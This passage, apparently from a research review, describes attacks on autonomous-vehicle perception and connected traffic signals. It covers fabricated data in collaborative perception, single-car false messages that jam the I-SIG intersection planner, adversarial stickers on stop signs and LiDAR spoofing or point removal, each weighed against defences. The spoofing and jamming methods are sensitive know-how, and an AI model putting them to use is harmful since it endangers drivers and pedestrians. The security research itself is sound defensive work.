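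Like the cone, the boards change the scene, not the sensors' signals. An attacker who sent false signals to several sensors at once would have to coordinate them. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) simulated one such attack, combining an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing to create a phantom. They also reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that few examined fusion.

### Vehicles that share what they detect

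All the sensors on one car view the road from nearly the same place. In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio, so a car can learn about objects its own sensors cannot detect. Another car's viewpoint could also reveal a phantom or a hidden obstacle. But relying on data from unknown vehicles gives attackers another way to interfere with a car's perception.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues at Michigan studied this risk with Qi Alfred Chen at Irvine in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023). Their attacker controls one of the participating vehicles and can send false data with a valid signature, much as in the attack on traffic lights. They tested three forms of sharing, in which vehicles exchange raw point clouds, feature maps (the intermediate results of a neural network) or lists of detected objects.

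The attacker creates a car in a raw point cloud by calculating where the LiDAR's beams would hit a digital model of a car and moving the points there. The fake points obey the geometry that defences such as CARLO check. The attacker hides a real car by covering it with points from a shape that the detector tends not to recognise. Altering feature maps instead requires white-box access and an optimiser. The attacker calculates each change from one scan and applies it to the next in order to keep up with the LiDAR.

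The table gives success rates in 300 simulated scenarios for each goal. An attack to create a car counted as successful if the detector drew a box that overlapped the chosen place at all, and an attack to hide a car did if no box overlapped it.

| Shared data | Create a false car | Hide a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw point clouds | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

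The last row shows the trade-off between phantoms and hidden objects. When vehicles combine their lists of detected objects, one vehicle can add a false car but cannot delete a real car that another vehicle reports. When they share raw data or feature maps, a single network processes everything together, so one vehicle can both add false cars and hide real ones.

### Comparing maps of free space

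As a defence, Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed Collaborative Anomaly Detection, or CAD. Each vehicle divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and sends this map to the others. If vehicle i marks an area as occupied (Oᵢ) and vehicle j marks it as free (Fⱼ), the conflict is their overlap:

Oᵢ ∩ Fⱼ

The software ignores very small overlaps, which can result from timing or position errors. It merges the maps, giving priority to the car's own, and compares the merged map with the detected objects. A detected car in a free area may be fake, and an occupied area without a detected object may contain a hidden one. The attacker can also send a false map, but cannot change the maps from other vehicles.

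The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5%, but the rates for individual attacks are between 81% and 84%. CAD needs at least one uncompromised vehicle with a view of the area. In the simulated scenarios, such vehicles covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the target car, but coverage would be lower with fewer connected vehicles. False alarms were more common with pedestrians, because small map errors matter more for small objects.

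The researchers also recorded eight scenarios at the Mcity test site with three cars that carried LiDAR, GPS and radio equipment. They applied the attacks to the recordings, so no car received false data while driving. In one scenario, a false car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attack hid an approaching car until it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. In every scenario, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. At 50 km/h a car travels about 21 metres in that time, enough for emergency braking on a dry road if the software reacts at once.

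### Shifting a real car by half a metre

An attacker can avoid CAD by making smaller changes. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that moves the reported position of a real car by up to half a metre. Moving a 4-metre-long car half a metre sideways creates a conflict of about 2 square metres, below CAD's threshold of roughly 2.7. CAD detected only 4.6% of shifts under half a metre, and between 5% and 13% of attacks in driving scenarios.

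A small error can still matter because the software uses successive positions to predict where a car is going. A few shifts towards the victim's lane can look like the start of a lane change. In a simulator where the victim's car responded to what it detected, these shifts caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 runs. Shifting the detected position of a stopped car out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs.

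The researchers' new defence, PoseGuard, compares the vehicles' feature maps only around objects that could affect the car's driving. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases, it detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated driving data, but only about half in data from real vehicles. It mainly detects the unusually strong features that the attacker uses to outweigh other vehicles' data. When the attacker kept the features at normal strength, larger shifts in single scans still succeeded in 42% to 68% of simulated cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of these attacks.

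Checking sensors or vehicles against each other makes attacks harder and rules out some simple ones. An attacker using a laser has to line up a phantom object with a real car, and someone who wants to hide an obstacle may have to fool three sensors at once. It does not guarantee protection, because one object can mislead several sensors and a false reading can be too small to count as a disagreement. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggested adding cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car, so that one shape would have to fool them from several angles, but did not test how many would be enough.

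## Can one car's false messages jam a smart intersection?

Cars that share sensor data can mislead one another about obstacles. In the traffic-light attack that Chen and colleagues studied in 2018, a car instead broadcasts a false position and speed for itself. It falsifies the data directly, without exploiting the physics of a sensor.

Ordinary traffic lights follow a fixed timetable or respond to detectors in the road. The Intelligent Traffic Signal System, or I-SIG, uses radio messages from the cars instead. It is part of MMITSS, a package sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. A team led by the University of Arizona built MMITSS and describes it in *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (2016). Chen and colleagues report that I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6% in road tests in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California.

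A roadside computer receives the messages from up to about 300 metres away. It estimates when each car will arrive by dividing the car's distance from the stop line by its speed. It then enters the car in a table covering the next 130 seconds and eight traffic movements, usually four straight ahead and four turning left. An algorithm compares possible sequences and lengths of green lights and chooses a plan with little total delay, the time all the cars together lose by slowing down and waiting.

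The plan consists of stages, such as green lights for the main street followed by green lights for the cross street. The system carries out only the first stage, then makes a new plan from new messages. Hardware limits how short or long a green light can be and prevents conflicting traffic movements from having green at the same time. False messages can therefore delay traffic, but Feng and colleagues consider it difficult to cause a crash with them.

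### One late car

Chen and colleagues found that one false car could increase total delay, even though I-SIG typically weighs the delays of more than 100 cars. They added one false car to 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried every arrival time and movement. The most damaging choice increased total delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. In all of these cases, the false car was due to arrive very late. They named this weakness the "last vehicle advantage".

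The vulnerability arises because I-SIG by default plans only two stages ahead, which gives each movement one green light. The algorithm first finds the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then picks the one with the least delay. It will therefore hold a green light for a single late car, up to the maximum green time, however much that delays everyone else.

Suppose the cars waiting on the main street need 10 seconds of green, and ten cars are waiting on the cross street. The attacker reports a car on the main street 150 metres away, moving at 5 metres per second, so it should arrive in 30 seconds. The main street now gets 30 seconds of green instead of 10, and the ten real cars each wait 20 seconds longer, 200 seconds in total. A planner that looked four stages ahead could give the main street 10 seconds and the cross street 15, then return to the main street before the imaginary car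 arrived. (The example leaves out yellow lights.)

The developers told Chen and colleagues that they chose two stages because planning three took more than 3 seconds on their roadside computers, not counting other calculations. A plan has to be ready within the minimum green time, typically 5 to 7 seconds. Without an attacker, delay in the snapshots was only 6.5% higher with two stages than with five.

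With five stages, the late car lost its advantage, and the best attack increased delay by only 11.5%. The attacker could still request a green light for an empty lane that the system would otherwise have skipped, or report a car arriving a few seconds after a light was due to change.

Chen and colleagues calculated that the two-stage attack would leave traffic worse off than if the city had never installed I-SIG:

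(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) ≈ 1.234

That is 23.4% more delay than with the old lights. The calculation multiplies a result from road tests by one from a simulation, so it is only a rough guide.

### A queue of imaginary cars

The second weakness concerns cars without radios. If fewer than 95% of cars are equipped, I-SIG estimates where the others are before it plans the lights. For each lane, it finds the stopped equipped car that is furthest from the stop line and assumes that a queue fills the lane up to that point. It estimates the number of cars in the queue as

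n = L / 6.56

where L is the length of the queue in metres, and 6.56 metres is the space that one stopped car takes up.

An attacker can report a stopped car at the far end of an almost empty lane. If the lane is 300 metres long, this one message makes the system estimate a queue of about 46 cars and give the lane a long green light. On their website, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, the researchers call this the "curse of the transition period". Chen and colleagues cite an official estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years from when the government began requiring radios in new cars for 95% of cars to have them.

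Planning further ahead does not solve this problem. With five stages, a single false message of this kind increased delay by about 34%, whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the cars had radios.

### An hour of filmed traffic

Testing the attack on real traffic would have been unethical and too expensive, so Chen and colleagues simulated a real intersection near the Michigan campus. They filmed it from 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 May 2017, counted the cars in each lane by hand and entered the counts into VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. The attacker's car could be parked at a nearby petrol station instead of joining the traffic.

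Trying every possible false message would take a laptop about 8 minutes, but the attacker has only about 5 seconds between stages. The researchers therefore wrote a program that tries only the most promising options, an average of 4 to 29. It attacked every time I-SIG made a plan. The table gives the increase in total delay over an hour, based on three runs per setting. The two-stage results use the late car. The five-stage results use the imaginary queue, except when every car has a radio and I-SIG does not estimate queues.

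| Cars with radios | Two-stage planning | Five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The imaginary queue did far more damage here than in the single snapshots because its effects built up. A planner with five stages may leave some cars for a later green light, and the next false message can delay the same cars again. Queues in the short left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. I-SIG then counted more than 80 cars, real and imaginary, in the lanes going straight ahead, so it gave the left-turning cars the shortest possible green, and their queue kept blocking the other lanes.

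In one run, the northbound approach began to jam after about 19 minutes, and the jams kept returning until the end of the hour. Nearly 600 cars arrived during that time. A trip that normally took 28 seconds took more than 6 times as long for half of them and over 7 minutes for 22%.

That run used five-stage planning, which the roadside computers of the time were too slow to run. An intersection with the default settings would have had the smaller, though still large, increases in the table's middle column. The comparison also shows a risk in one of the defences that Chen and colleagues propose, installing faster roadside computers. Faster computers would remove the late car's advantage, but they could also allow the worst jams as long as many cars lack radios. The researchers consider a better algorithm for the transition period more urgent.

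### What a signed message guarantees

The Department of Transportation designed a certificate system to protect the messages that cars send. Each radio unit signs every message with its secret key, and the receiver checks the signature against a certificate that an authority issued. This stops the lights from accepting messages from people without a certificate and stops one car from posing as another.

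But an attacker can get a valid signature for a false position in more than one way. Feng and colleagues cite a master's thesis describing a flaw in one model of radio unit that gave an intruder full control and access to its certificates. An attacker can also leave the radio unit alone and change the sensor data on the car's internal network, and the unit will sign the false values. I-SIG checked only whether a reported position lay within its map of the intersection, so a car at the petrol station could claim to be in any lane.

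Certificates still limit the attack. They tie each false message to a real device, so an attacker needs many certificates to add many fake cars directly. The authority can also revoke a certificate once someone identifies the car sending false messages.

### Attacks without the source code

The 2018 attack was a white-box attack, since I-SIG's source code is public. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (2021), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed without the source code. The cars and the lights both broadcast their data, so anyone nearby can record I-SIG's inputs and outputs. The researchers used 30 hours of simulated traffic to train decision trees, a simple kind of machine-learning model, to predict the length of each green light. For the first light in a stage, the predictions were off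 by about half a second on average. When the decision trees controlled the simulated lights in place of I-SIG, delay rose by only 1.5%.

Using the copy to plan the attack, the researchers increased total delay by 19% with one false car at a time and by 23% with several. They conclude that the attack can cancel the whole benefit of I-SIG, based on an earlier study's estimate that the system reduces delay by at most 16.33%. An attack would cancel a 16.33% reduction by adding 1/(1 − 0.1633) − 1, or about 19.5%, to the delay. To cancel the 26.6% reduction from the road tests, it would have to add about 36%. The black-box attack is clearly harmful, but whether it would leave drivers worse off than the old lights depends on which estimate is right.

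Feng and colleagues sent the false messages over real radios at a Michigan test track, with simulated cars and lights. They also made the attack harder by requiring the false car to drive plausibly, with realistic acceleration and a safe distance from the cars around it. When all cars had radios, their program found a suitable path for the false car in only 52.4% of signal cycles. When half of them did, it succeeded in about 75%. The late car increased average delay by 23.0% in the first setting and 17.6% in the second. An imaginary queue, limited to 15 cars, increased it by 8.7%.

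### Checking messages against roadside cameras

As a defence, Feng and colleagues compared the cars' paths with one another. A car that slows down far from the intersection with nothing in front of it stands out from normal traffic. Their software, trained on 10 hours of simulated driving, detected 95.2% to 100% of the false paths it checked and wrongly flagged 1.1% to 4.9% of real ones. However, it needs enough normal paths for comparison, and it failed to detect a false car that drove past at normal speed, though such a car does little harm.

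Chen and colleagues had suggested checking the messages against sensors that the attacker does not control, such as the detectors already buried at the stop line. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues from Irvine, Purdue and Michigan built a system that uses roadside cameras to detect false messages. Their main difficulty was range, because a typical traffic camera detects cars up to about 91 metres away, while the false cars in the 2018 attacks were usually around 300 metres from the intersection.

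The detector therefore starts with the cars that the camera can confirm and works outwards. It uses a standard model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where the next car should be:

r₂ = r₁ + vτ + d

Here r₁ is the distance from the intersection to the car in front, v is that car's speed, τ is a driver's reaction time and d is the gap between stopped cars. The further a car's reported position is from r₂, the more suspicious it is. Cars without radios complicate this, so the detector waits a few seconds for them to come into the camera's view and then calculates where they must have been.

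In the simulations, the attacking car was always among the five most suspicious, but so were some real cars, such as ones changing lanes. The detector therefore reruns I-SIG five times, leaving out a different one of these cars each time. If leaving out a car reduces the planned delay by more than a set percentage, the detector flags that car. An attacker who wants to cause delay cannot easily avoid this test.

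Shen and colleagues tested the detector on the same simulated intersection. When every car had a radio, the detector caught all the attacks without a false alarm. The table shows the share of attacks it caught when fewer cars had radios, at two settings.

| Cars with radios | 7% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 69.6% |

I-SIG made between 70 and 140 plans in each simulation of about 67 minutes, so a false-alarm rate of 7% would mean roughly five to ten false alarms an hour. Shen and colleagues suggest combining the results from several plans before accusing a car. That seems practical, because the jams take about 18 minutes to build up. The detector also worked with camera errors three times the normal size. When it had to keep up with live traffic, false alarms rose by at most 5 percentage points. The researchers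 tested it only against the two attacks from 2018, and an attacker who knew about the detector might choose less suspicious positions and accept a smaller jam.

### What became of the pilots

When Chen and colleagues published the attack, their website listed New York and Tampa as cities where I-SIG was being installed. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Balke, Simek and Rafferty, 2022), written for the Department of Transportation, reports that neither city used it for regular signal control during the main trial. Tampa could not get it fully working in time and kept working on it afterwards. New York ran a related application, which supplied data from cars for signal control, in test mode only.

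Tampa also had too few equipped cars, with 1,020 of the 1,600 it had planned. In ITS Digest's *Keeping the Green Wave Going*, the project describes using roadside cameras and radar to find the end of each queue instead. This happens to protect against the imaginary queue, because one car's message no longer determines the queue's length. The Department of Transportation's description of I-SIG, in *Arterial Management*, also includes roadside measurements of cars without radios. The version that Chen and colleagues attacked estimated those cars from the messages alone.

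The certificates also caused practical trouble. Balke and colleagues found that the pilot sites did much of their testing with the certificate system off, and that some applications stopped working properly when they switched it on. The federal government never issued the expected rule requiring radios in new cars. The Tampa pilot has since ended, after a final phase with Honda, Hyundai and Toyota, according to TollRoadsNews' *THEA Concludes Multiyear Demonstration Of CV Technology's Safety Potential*.

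MMITSS is still in use on a small scale. Caltrans (2024), California's transport department, describes a test bed where connected vehicles can use it to request a green light. The department is writing manuals for the software under a project due to end in December 2026, according to *Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Application Development* (2025). A developer's project page, *Developing V2X System for Traffic Signal Control*, describes adapting MMITSS to give buses priority in Ann Arbor and installing it on Detroit's QLine streetcar route.

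Many more American intersections now have some kind of connected equipment. Georgia has more than 1,200, according to METRO Magazine, and Manchester, New Hampshire, switched on equipment at 22 intersections in August 2026, according to Kurrant's *City Of Manchester Activates Smart Traffic Signals* (2026). We can't reliably infer from these counts how many intersections the attack could affect, because "connected" can mean several things. In Utah, the lights broadcast their status to vehicles, according to Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified CIs* (2026), and a false message from a car does not change the lights unless the controller also uses such messages for timing. Alabama is extending a system that uses vehicle data to monitor how well its 1,149 state-managed signals perform, according to another Kurrant article (2026), which is different from letting a car's message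 set the next green light.

Feng and colleagues knew of no real attacks on signal control systems that use connected vehicles, largely, they say, because these systems are still in development. They warn that applications for priority vehicles bring a different risk, since an attacker could pose as an ambulance to get a green light. Certificates are more useful against that attack if they record which vehicles are entitled to priority.

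## How far do these attacks go beyond altering pixels?

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who can change every pixel of an image, but only slightly. An attacker with a laser or a loudspeaker can make large changes but has little choice about which ones. A more basic difference is that several of the sensor attacks succeed without any machine-learning model making a mistake.

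### Three parameters and two million numbers

In the 2019 LiDAR attack, Cao and colleagues adjusted only three parameters, for the rotation, distance and height of their false points. An attacker working in the usual pixel style could adjust all 2,097,152 numbers in the 8 × 512 × 512 grid that Apollo's neural network received.

Their 60 points could fall into at most 60 cells of the grid. Two of the eight values in each cell, its direction and distance, never change, so the attack could alter at most

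60 × 6 = 360

numbers, or about 0.02% of the grid. But it could alter them a lot. A false point can raise the greatest height in a cell from zero to 1.5 metres, a jump that a limit on small changes would forbid. Neither attacker can do everything the other can, so a network's resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other.

A sensor attack that uses sound to blur a camera's picture can change nearly every pixel, often by a large amount, although the attacker controls just four false movements. With both the blur and the false points, the attacker can adjust only a few quantities.

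Sensor attackers also control the error less precisely than pixel attackers do, and they have to sustain it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate attacks by precision (how exactly the attacker controls the error) and continuity (how reliably the error lasts from one frame to the next). In the usual pixel threat model, the attacker has perfect precision and often alters only a single image. In one experiment they cite, sustaining a false prediction of a vehicle's path for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

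### Stickers on a stop sign

Stickers on a road sign fall between pixel attacks and sensor attacks. They can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but they have to stay on the sign and work from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that made a neural network misread a stop sign. Three of the nine authors were at Michigan, including Kevin Eykholt and Chaowei Xiao, who later worked on the 2019 LiDAR paper.

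They looked for the colour change δ that minimises

λ ‖M δ‖ + N + E[J(f(x + T(M δ)), y′)]

The mask M confines the change to the stickers' area, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. J falls as the output of the network f gets closer to the wrong label y′. E averages over photographs x of the sign under different conditions, and T shifts and turns the stickers to match the sign in each photograph.

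The network classified the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 test positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away, though its confidence was below 0.5 at four of them. When the researchers filmed the sign from a car driving at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against a second network, it succeeded at 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames.

These were white-box attacks on classifiers, which label a picture of a sign that has already been cropped. The researchers cropped the pictures by hand, and the success rates fell to 70% and 60% when they cropped them partly at random. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised that objection in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did fool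 a detector, so the objection applies to the original stickers but doesn't rule out the general approach.

The stickers on the sign were visible, but they looked like ordinary graffiti. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that leaves the sign untouched and places a dotted sticker on the camera's lens. This attack is a borderline case because the camera correctly records the light that gets through the sticker, but the picture no longer matches the road.

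### What each attacker needs

The table compares these attacks with the ones on sensors and traffic lights.

| Attack | Where the false information enters | Must a learned model err? | What the attacker must know | What a bystander might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | Stored image | Yes | The model's internals, or its answers to many trial images | Nothing |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Object | Yes | The model's internals | Apparent graffiti |
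| Reshaped traffic cone | Object | Yes | The internals of the camera and LiDAR networks | A slightly misshapen cone |
| Sound at an accelerometer | Moving mass in the chip | No | Resonant frequency and, for fine control, sampling rate | A loud, high tone, unless it is ultrasound |
| Laser at a microphone | Diaphragm and chip | No | Where the microphone opening is | A spot of light, unless it is infrared |
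| Sound at a stabilised camera | Camera's motion sensors | Yes | Resonant frequency and the detector's output | A speaker near the camera |
| Laser adds an optimised obstacle (2019) | LiDAR receiver | Yes | Firing pattern and the network's internals | A small device by the road |
| Laser replays a hidden car (2020) | LiDAR receiver | Yes | Firing pattern | A small device by the road |
| Laser erases an obstacle | LiDAR receiver | No | Firing pattern | A small device by the road |
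| False vehicle message | Radio message | No | The planning method, or recordings of its inputs and outputs | A traffic jam |

Recent papers disagree about how much a LiDAR attacker has to know. Khan and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar rely on white-box access. Zhang, Panse and colleagues treat LiDAR spoofing as a black-box attack that needs only the sensor's publicly available scan pattern. The survey's description fits the 2019 attack, but an attacker can replay a hidden car or erase an obstacle without knowing anything about the network, as long as they know the LiDAR's timing.

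According to *OBJVanish* (2025), spoofing takes special equipment and expertise, and altering a point cloud directly requires access to the sensor's data, but anyone can put an object by the road. The paper promotes a method for designing such objects, which may bias its comparison, but Khan and colleagues also consider physical objects the more accessible means of attack.

### When no model is wrong

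A robust model is one that gives the same answer when its input changes slightly:

f(x′) = f(x)  whenever  ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This helps when x′ is a stop sign with a faint pattern over it, because the right answer is still "stop sign", but not when the sensor has already replaced x with something quite different. The software behind the accelerometer processed the false readings as designed, and the speech recogniser correctly transcribed the words carried by the laser.

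The Google Home Mini recognised fewer of the laser's commands as the distance grew, so a recogniser that handled faint or distorted speech better would probably have let the attack work from farther away.

A perfect detector would not help either when a laser erases every point from a pedestrian, because the point cloud it received would have nobody in it. Phantom cars can also be beyond a detector's power to reject. Accepting 60 false points as a car is a detector error, but even a perfect detector would accept around 1,500 points in a real car's pattern. So the model's weaknesses matter most to an attacker with poor equipment, and better training would help less as lasers improved.

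### Which pixel defences carry over

**Adversarial training.** The standard method trains the network on the most damaging changes that the attacker is allowed to make:

min over θ of E[max L(f(x + δ; θ), y)],  with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner step searches for the change δ that most increases the error L, and the outer step adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error. This trains the network to resist changes within the limit, but may give it little protection against others.

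Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested how well adversarial training on pixel attacks protects against stickers, which they added to the images digitally. Under strong attacks, even the best adversarially trained network recognised fewer than half of the stop signs. In a similar test of face recognition, a printed pattern on the frames of a person's glasses reduced accuracy to below 40%. The networks did much better against the pixel attacks they had trained on, which suggests that the training worked but prepared them for a different kind of attack.

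Wu and colleagues then trained networks against a simulated attacker who could place a small rectangle anywhere in an image and fill it with any pattern. This made the networks highly robust to the glasses and the stickers, although neither is a rectangle. Adversarial training can therefore work against attacks it didn't simulate if they resemble the simulated one.

For LiDAR, even training a detector on the attack it will face may not be enough. When Sun and colleagues trained detectors on their own fake cars, most attacks still succeeded. The fake points were copies of a real car's, whereas a sticker leaves most of a stop sign visible. Newer designs alone do not seem to solve the problem either. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that recent detectors are as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as older ones.

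Some defences come with a certified bound, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for images, adds random noise to the picture many times and takes the most common label. Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy was slightly above 60% for stop signs with stickers but below 20% for the glasses, even under fairly weak attacks. The proof still holds, but it covers small changes spread over the picture, and the printed pattern is a large change in one place.

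Certificates for point clouds can fit a laser attacker better, because they count points. *PointGuard* (2021) classifies many small random samples of a point cloud and takes the most common label. If an attacker adds r false points to n real ones, the share of samples of k points that contain no false point is roughly

(n / (n + r))ᵏ

With 1,000 real points and samples of 16, ten false points leave about 85% of the samples free of false points, so a majority can still be right. Sixty false points leave only about 39% free of them, too few for the guarantee to hold. Smaller samples would tolerate more false points but show less of the object's shape. PointGuard estimates the votes from a limited number of samples, so its certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *PointCert* (2023) offers certificates that are always correct.

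Both methods certify the label of a whole point cloud. A car's software has to find an unknown number of objects in a road scene, which is harder to certify. If a laser removes all of a pedestrian's points, no points are left to classify.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) covers rotation and other changes to an object's whole shape. Its certificate shows that a model will still recognize a chair, for example, after the chair is rotated. Rotation was also one of the three parameters in the 2019 attack, but there the attacker rotated false points to find a place where the network would mistake them for a car.

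Smoothing an image can weaken a faint pattern that an attacker has added. It works less well against the large changes a sensor attack can cause, and smoothing the sensor data stopped only about a third of the attacks with the reshaped cone. When sound has blurred an image, Ji and colleagues suggest sharpening it before detection.

In an accelerometer, the filter has to come before the analog-to-digital converter, because software cannot undo aliasing. Attackers can also exploit filters. The laser attack that removes pedestrians from LiDAR data works because LiDAR systems discard points that seem too close to the sensor.

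The most effective checks against sensor attacks rely on the attacker's physical limits, so they have no real counterpart in the pixel threat model. A laser that cannot produce enough points leaves gaps in a fake car, and one that erases an obstacle leaves a gap in the scan. Zhang, Luo and colleagues similarly note that attackers often lack the precision or continuity to keep a false object consistent from frame to frame, so software can look for the inconsistency. Detecting an attack is not enough to resist it, however. As Wu and colleagues observe, even a perfect detector doesn't settle what to do with the bad input, and a car that detects false LiDAR data still has to determine whether to brake.

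### An old problem of radar and satellite navigation

Engineers have known about spoofing and jamming for decades. Aircraft drop flares to mislead heat-seeking missiles. In satellite navigation, an attacker can send forged signals that match the real ones in frequency and timing, gradually overpower them and then lead the receiver away from its true position. Some radar attackers observe the victim's signals and predict the next ones, much as LiDAR attackers do with laser pulses. The hardware defences are also similar. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list radars that vary their frequencies at random and newer LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses.

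The objection is largely right about the physical side of LiDAR spoofing, but it fits the attacks on accelerometers and microphones less well. A radar spoofer sends radio waves to a receiver built for radio waves, while the Michigan experiments used sound to attack accelerometers, which measure movement, and light to attack microphones. An engineer who protected these chips only against false signals of the expected kind would have missed both attacks.

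In a talk, Chen said the success rate in the 2019 study rose from 0% to 75% when the researchers combined spoofing with an attack on the neural network, using the same laser. An engineer who sets a radar's detection threshold can calculate how strong a false echo must be to exceed it. But Baidu's model had learned to detect cars from data, so the researchers had to search for arrangements of 60 points that it would classify as a car.

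Conventional software can also give an attacker this kind of leverage. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that sends false satellite signals just when the car's position estimate depends on them most, which can take the car off the road. The traffic-light attack caused a long delay with one false message, and no neural network was involved. A learned model differs in that its weaknesses can change whenever someone retrains or replaces it, as happened between the Apollo version attacked in 2019 and version 5.0.

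## Would the attacks work on today's vehicles on the road?

In 2019, Cao and colleagues fired their laser at a stationary LiDAR indoors and added the false points to recordings of a drive. A roadside attacker would have to keep a beam on a small, moving sensor in daylight, starting far enough away to affect the car before it passes. The attack would also have to last for many scans, and the 2019 team tested this only with recordings. The car might have several LiDARs with overlapping views, and its software would probably be secret.

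Researchers at Irvine and at Keio University in Japan have since tested several of these conditions. Qi Alfred Chen, a co-author of the 2019 paper, worked on both of their main studies.

### Nine LiDARs instead of one

Most earlier attacks used the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine models: three older Velodynes and six sensors from 2019 to 2021.

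The researchers first improved the laser's optics and timing. From 10 metres away, they could place 6,131 false points on a VLP-16 indoors and 6,514 outdoors, compared with about 60 reliable points in 2019. Within one scan, the points were typically about 10 centimetres from their intended positions, although the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. That is enough to imitate a complete car without exploiting a weakness in the neural network, and it would leave few gaps for CARLO to detect.

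Daylight and distance had weakened the 2022 removal attack, but they made little difference here. Sato and colleagues suspect the earlier team's beam spread out too much. Their own evidence on sunlight is hard to judge because they give the daytime light level as 70 lux, about as dim as a hallway. This may be a misprint for 70,000 lux, which would be bright sunshine.

Only the VLP-16 allowed such precise control. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's wide beam reaches both receivers, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer models have features that prevent the attacker from predicting the timing or make the attacker's pulses distinguishable from the sensor's own. The table gives the number of points the researchers added or removed on seven of the sensors, including added points that were scattered at random.

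| LiDAR | Protective feature | Points added | Points removed with rapid pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

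The researchers had no laser suited to the Ouster's unusual wavelength, so its low figures do not show that it is well protected.

### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

A LiDAR with random timing waits a slightly different time before each pulse. Manufacturers added this feature to stop LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with one another, but it also makes the pulses hard for an attacker to predict. The Livox Horizon varies the interval between pulses from 4.0 to 4.3 microseconds. A prediction can therefore be wrong by up to 0.3 microseconds, which moves a false point by up to 45 metres. The false points end up scattered along the LiDAR's lines of sight instead of forming a phantom car.

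Sato and colleagues simulated the effect on five detectors trained on the KITTI road recordings. Without random timing, phantom cars fooled the detectors in 80% to 100% of cases, and random timing cut the average rates to between 16% and 34%. The results depended heavily on the training data. Scattered points fooled the PointPillars detector in 16% of cases when it was trained on Waymo's recordings, but in every case when it was trained on nuScenes, because the nuScenes version would report a car from as few as 10 points.

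Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR recognise its own pulses. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to vary the gap between them. It accepts an echo only if the gap matches. The researchers inferred this from the pulses they measured because they found no official description. Randomly timed attack pulses occasionally have the right gap, which accounts for the 113 points in the table.

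Those few points can be enough to create a phantom car. In simulation, 100 points picked at random from the shape of a car fooled the detectors with an average success rate only 3% lower than the full shape's. Fingerprinting was much better at protecting real objects, because an attacker who can change only about 100 points leaves most of a real car's points intact.

A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the total power. If a LiDAR sends N pulses for each measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power, and Sato and colleagues estimate that the range falls from R to

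R / √N

so four pulses instead of one would halve it. Random timing has no such cost, and they recommend it for all future LiDARs.

### Hiding objects from newer sensors

Random timing does not stop an attack that needs no prediction. High-frequency removal floods the LiDAR with about a million false pulses a second and scatters the points over distances of up to

c / 2f = 150 metres

where c is the speed of light and f the pulse rate. In one test, an Apollo detector missed five real cars in front of the LiDAR for more than 10 seconds.

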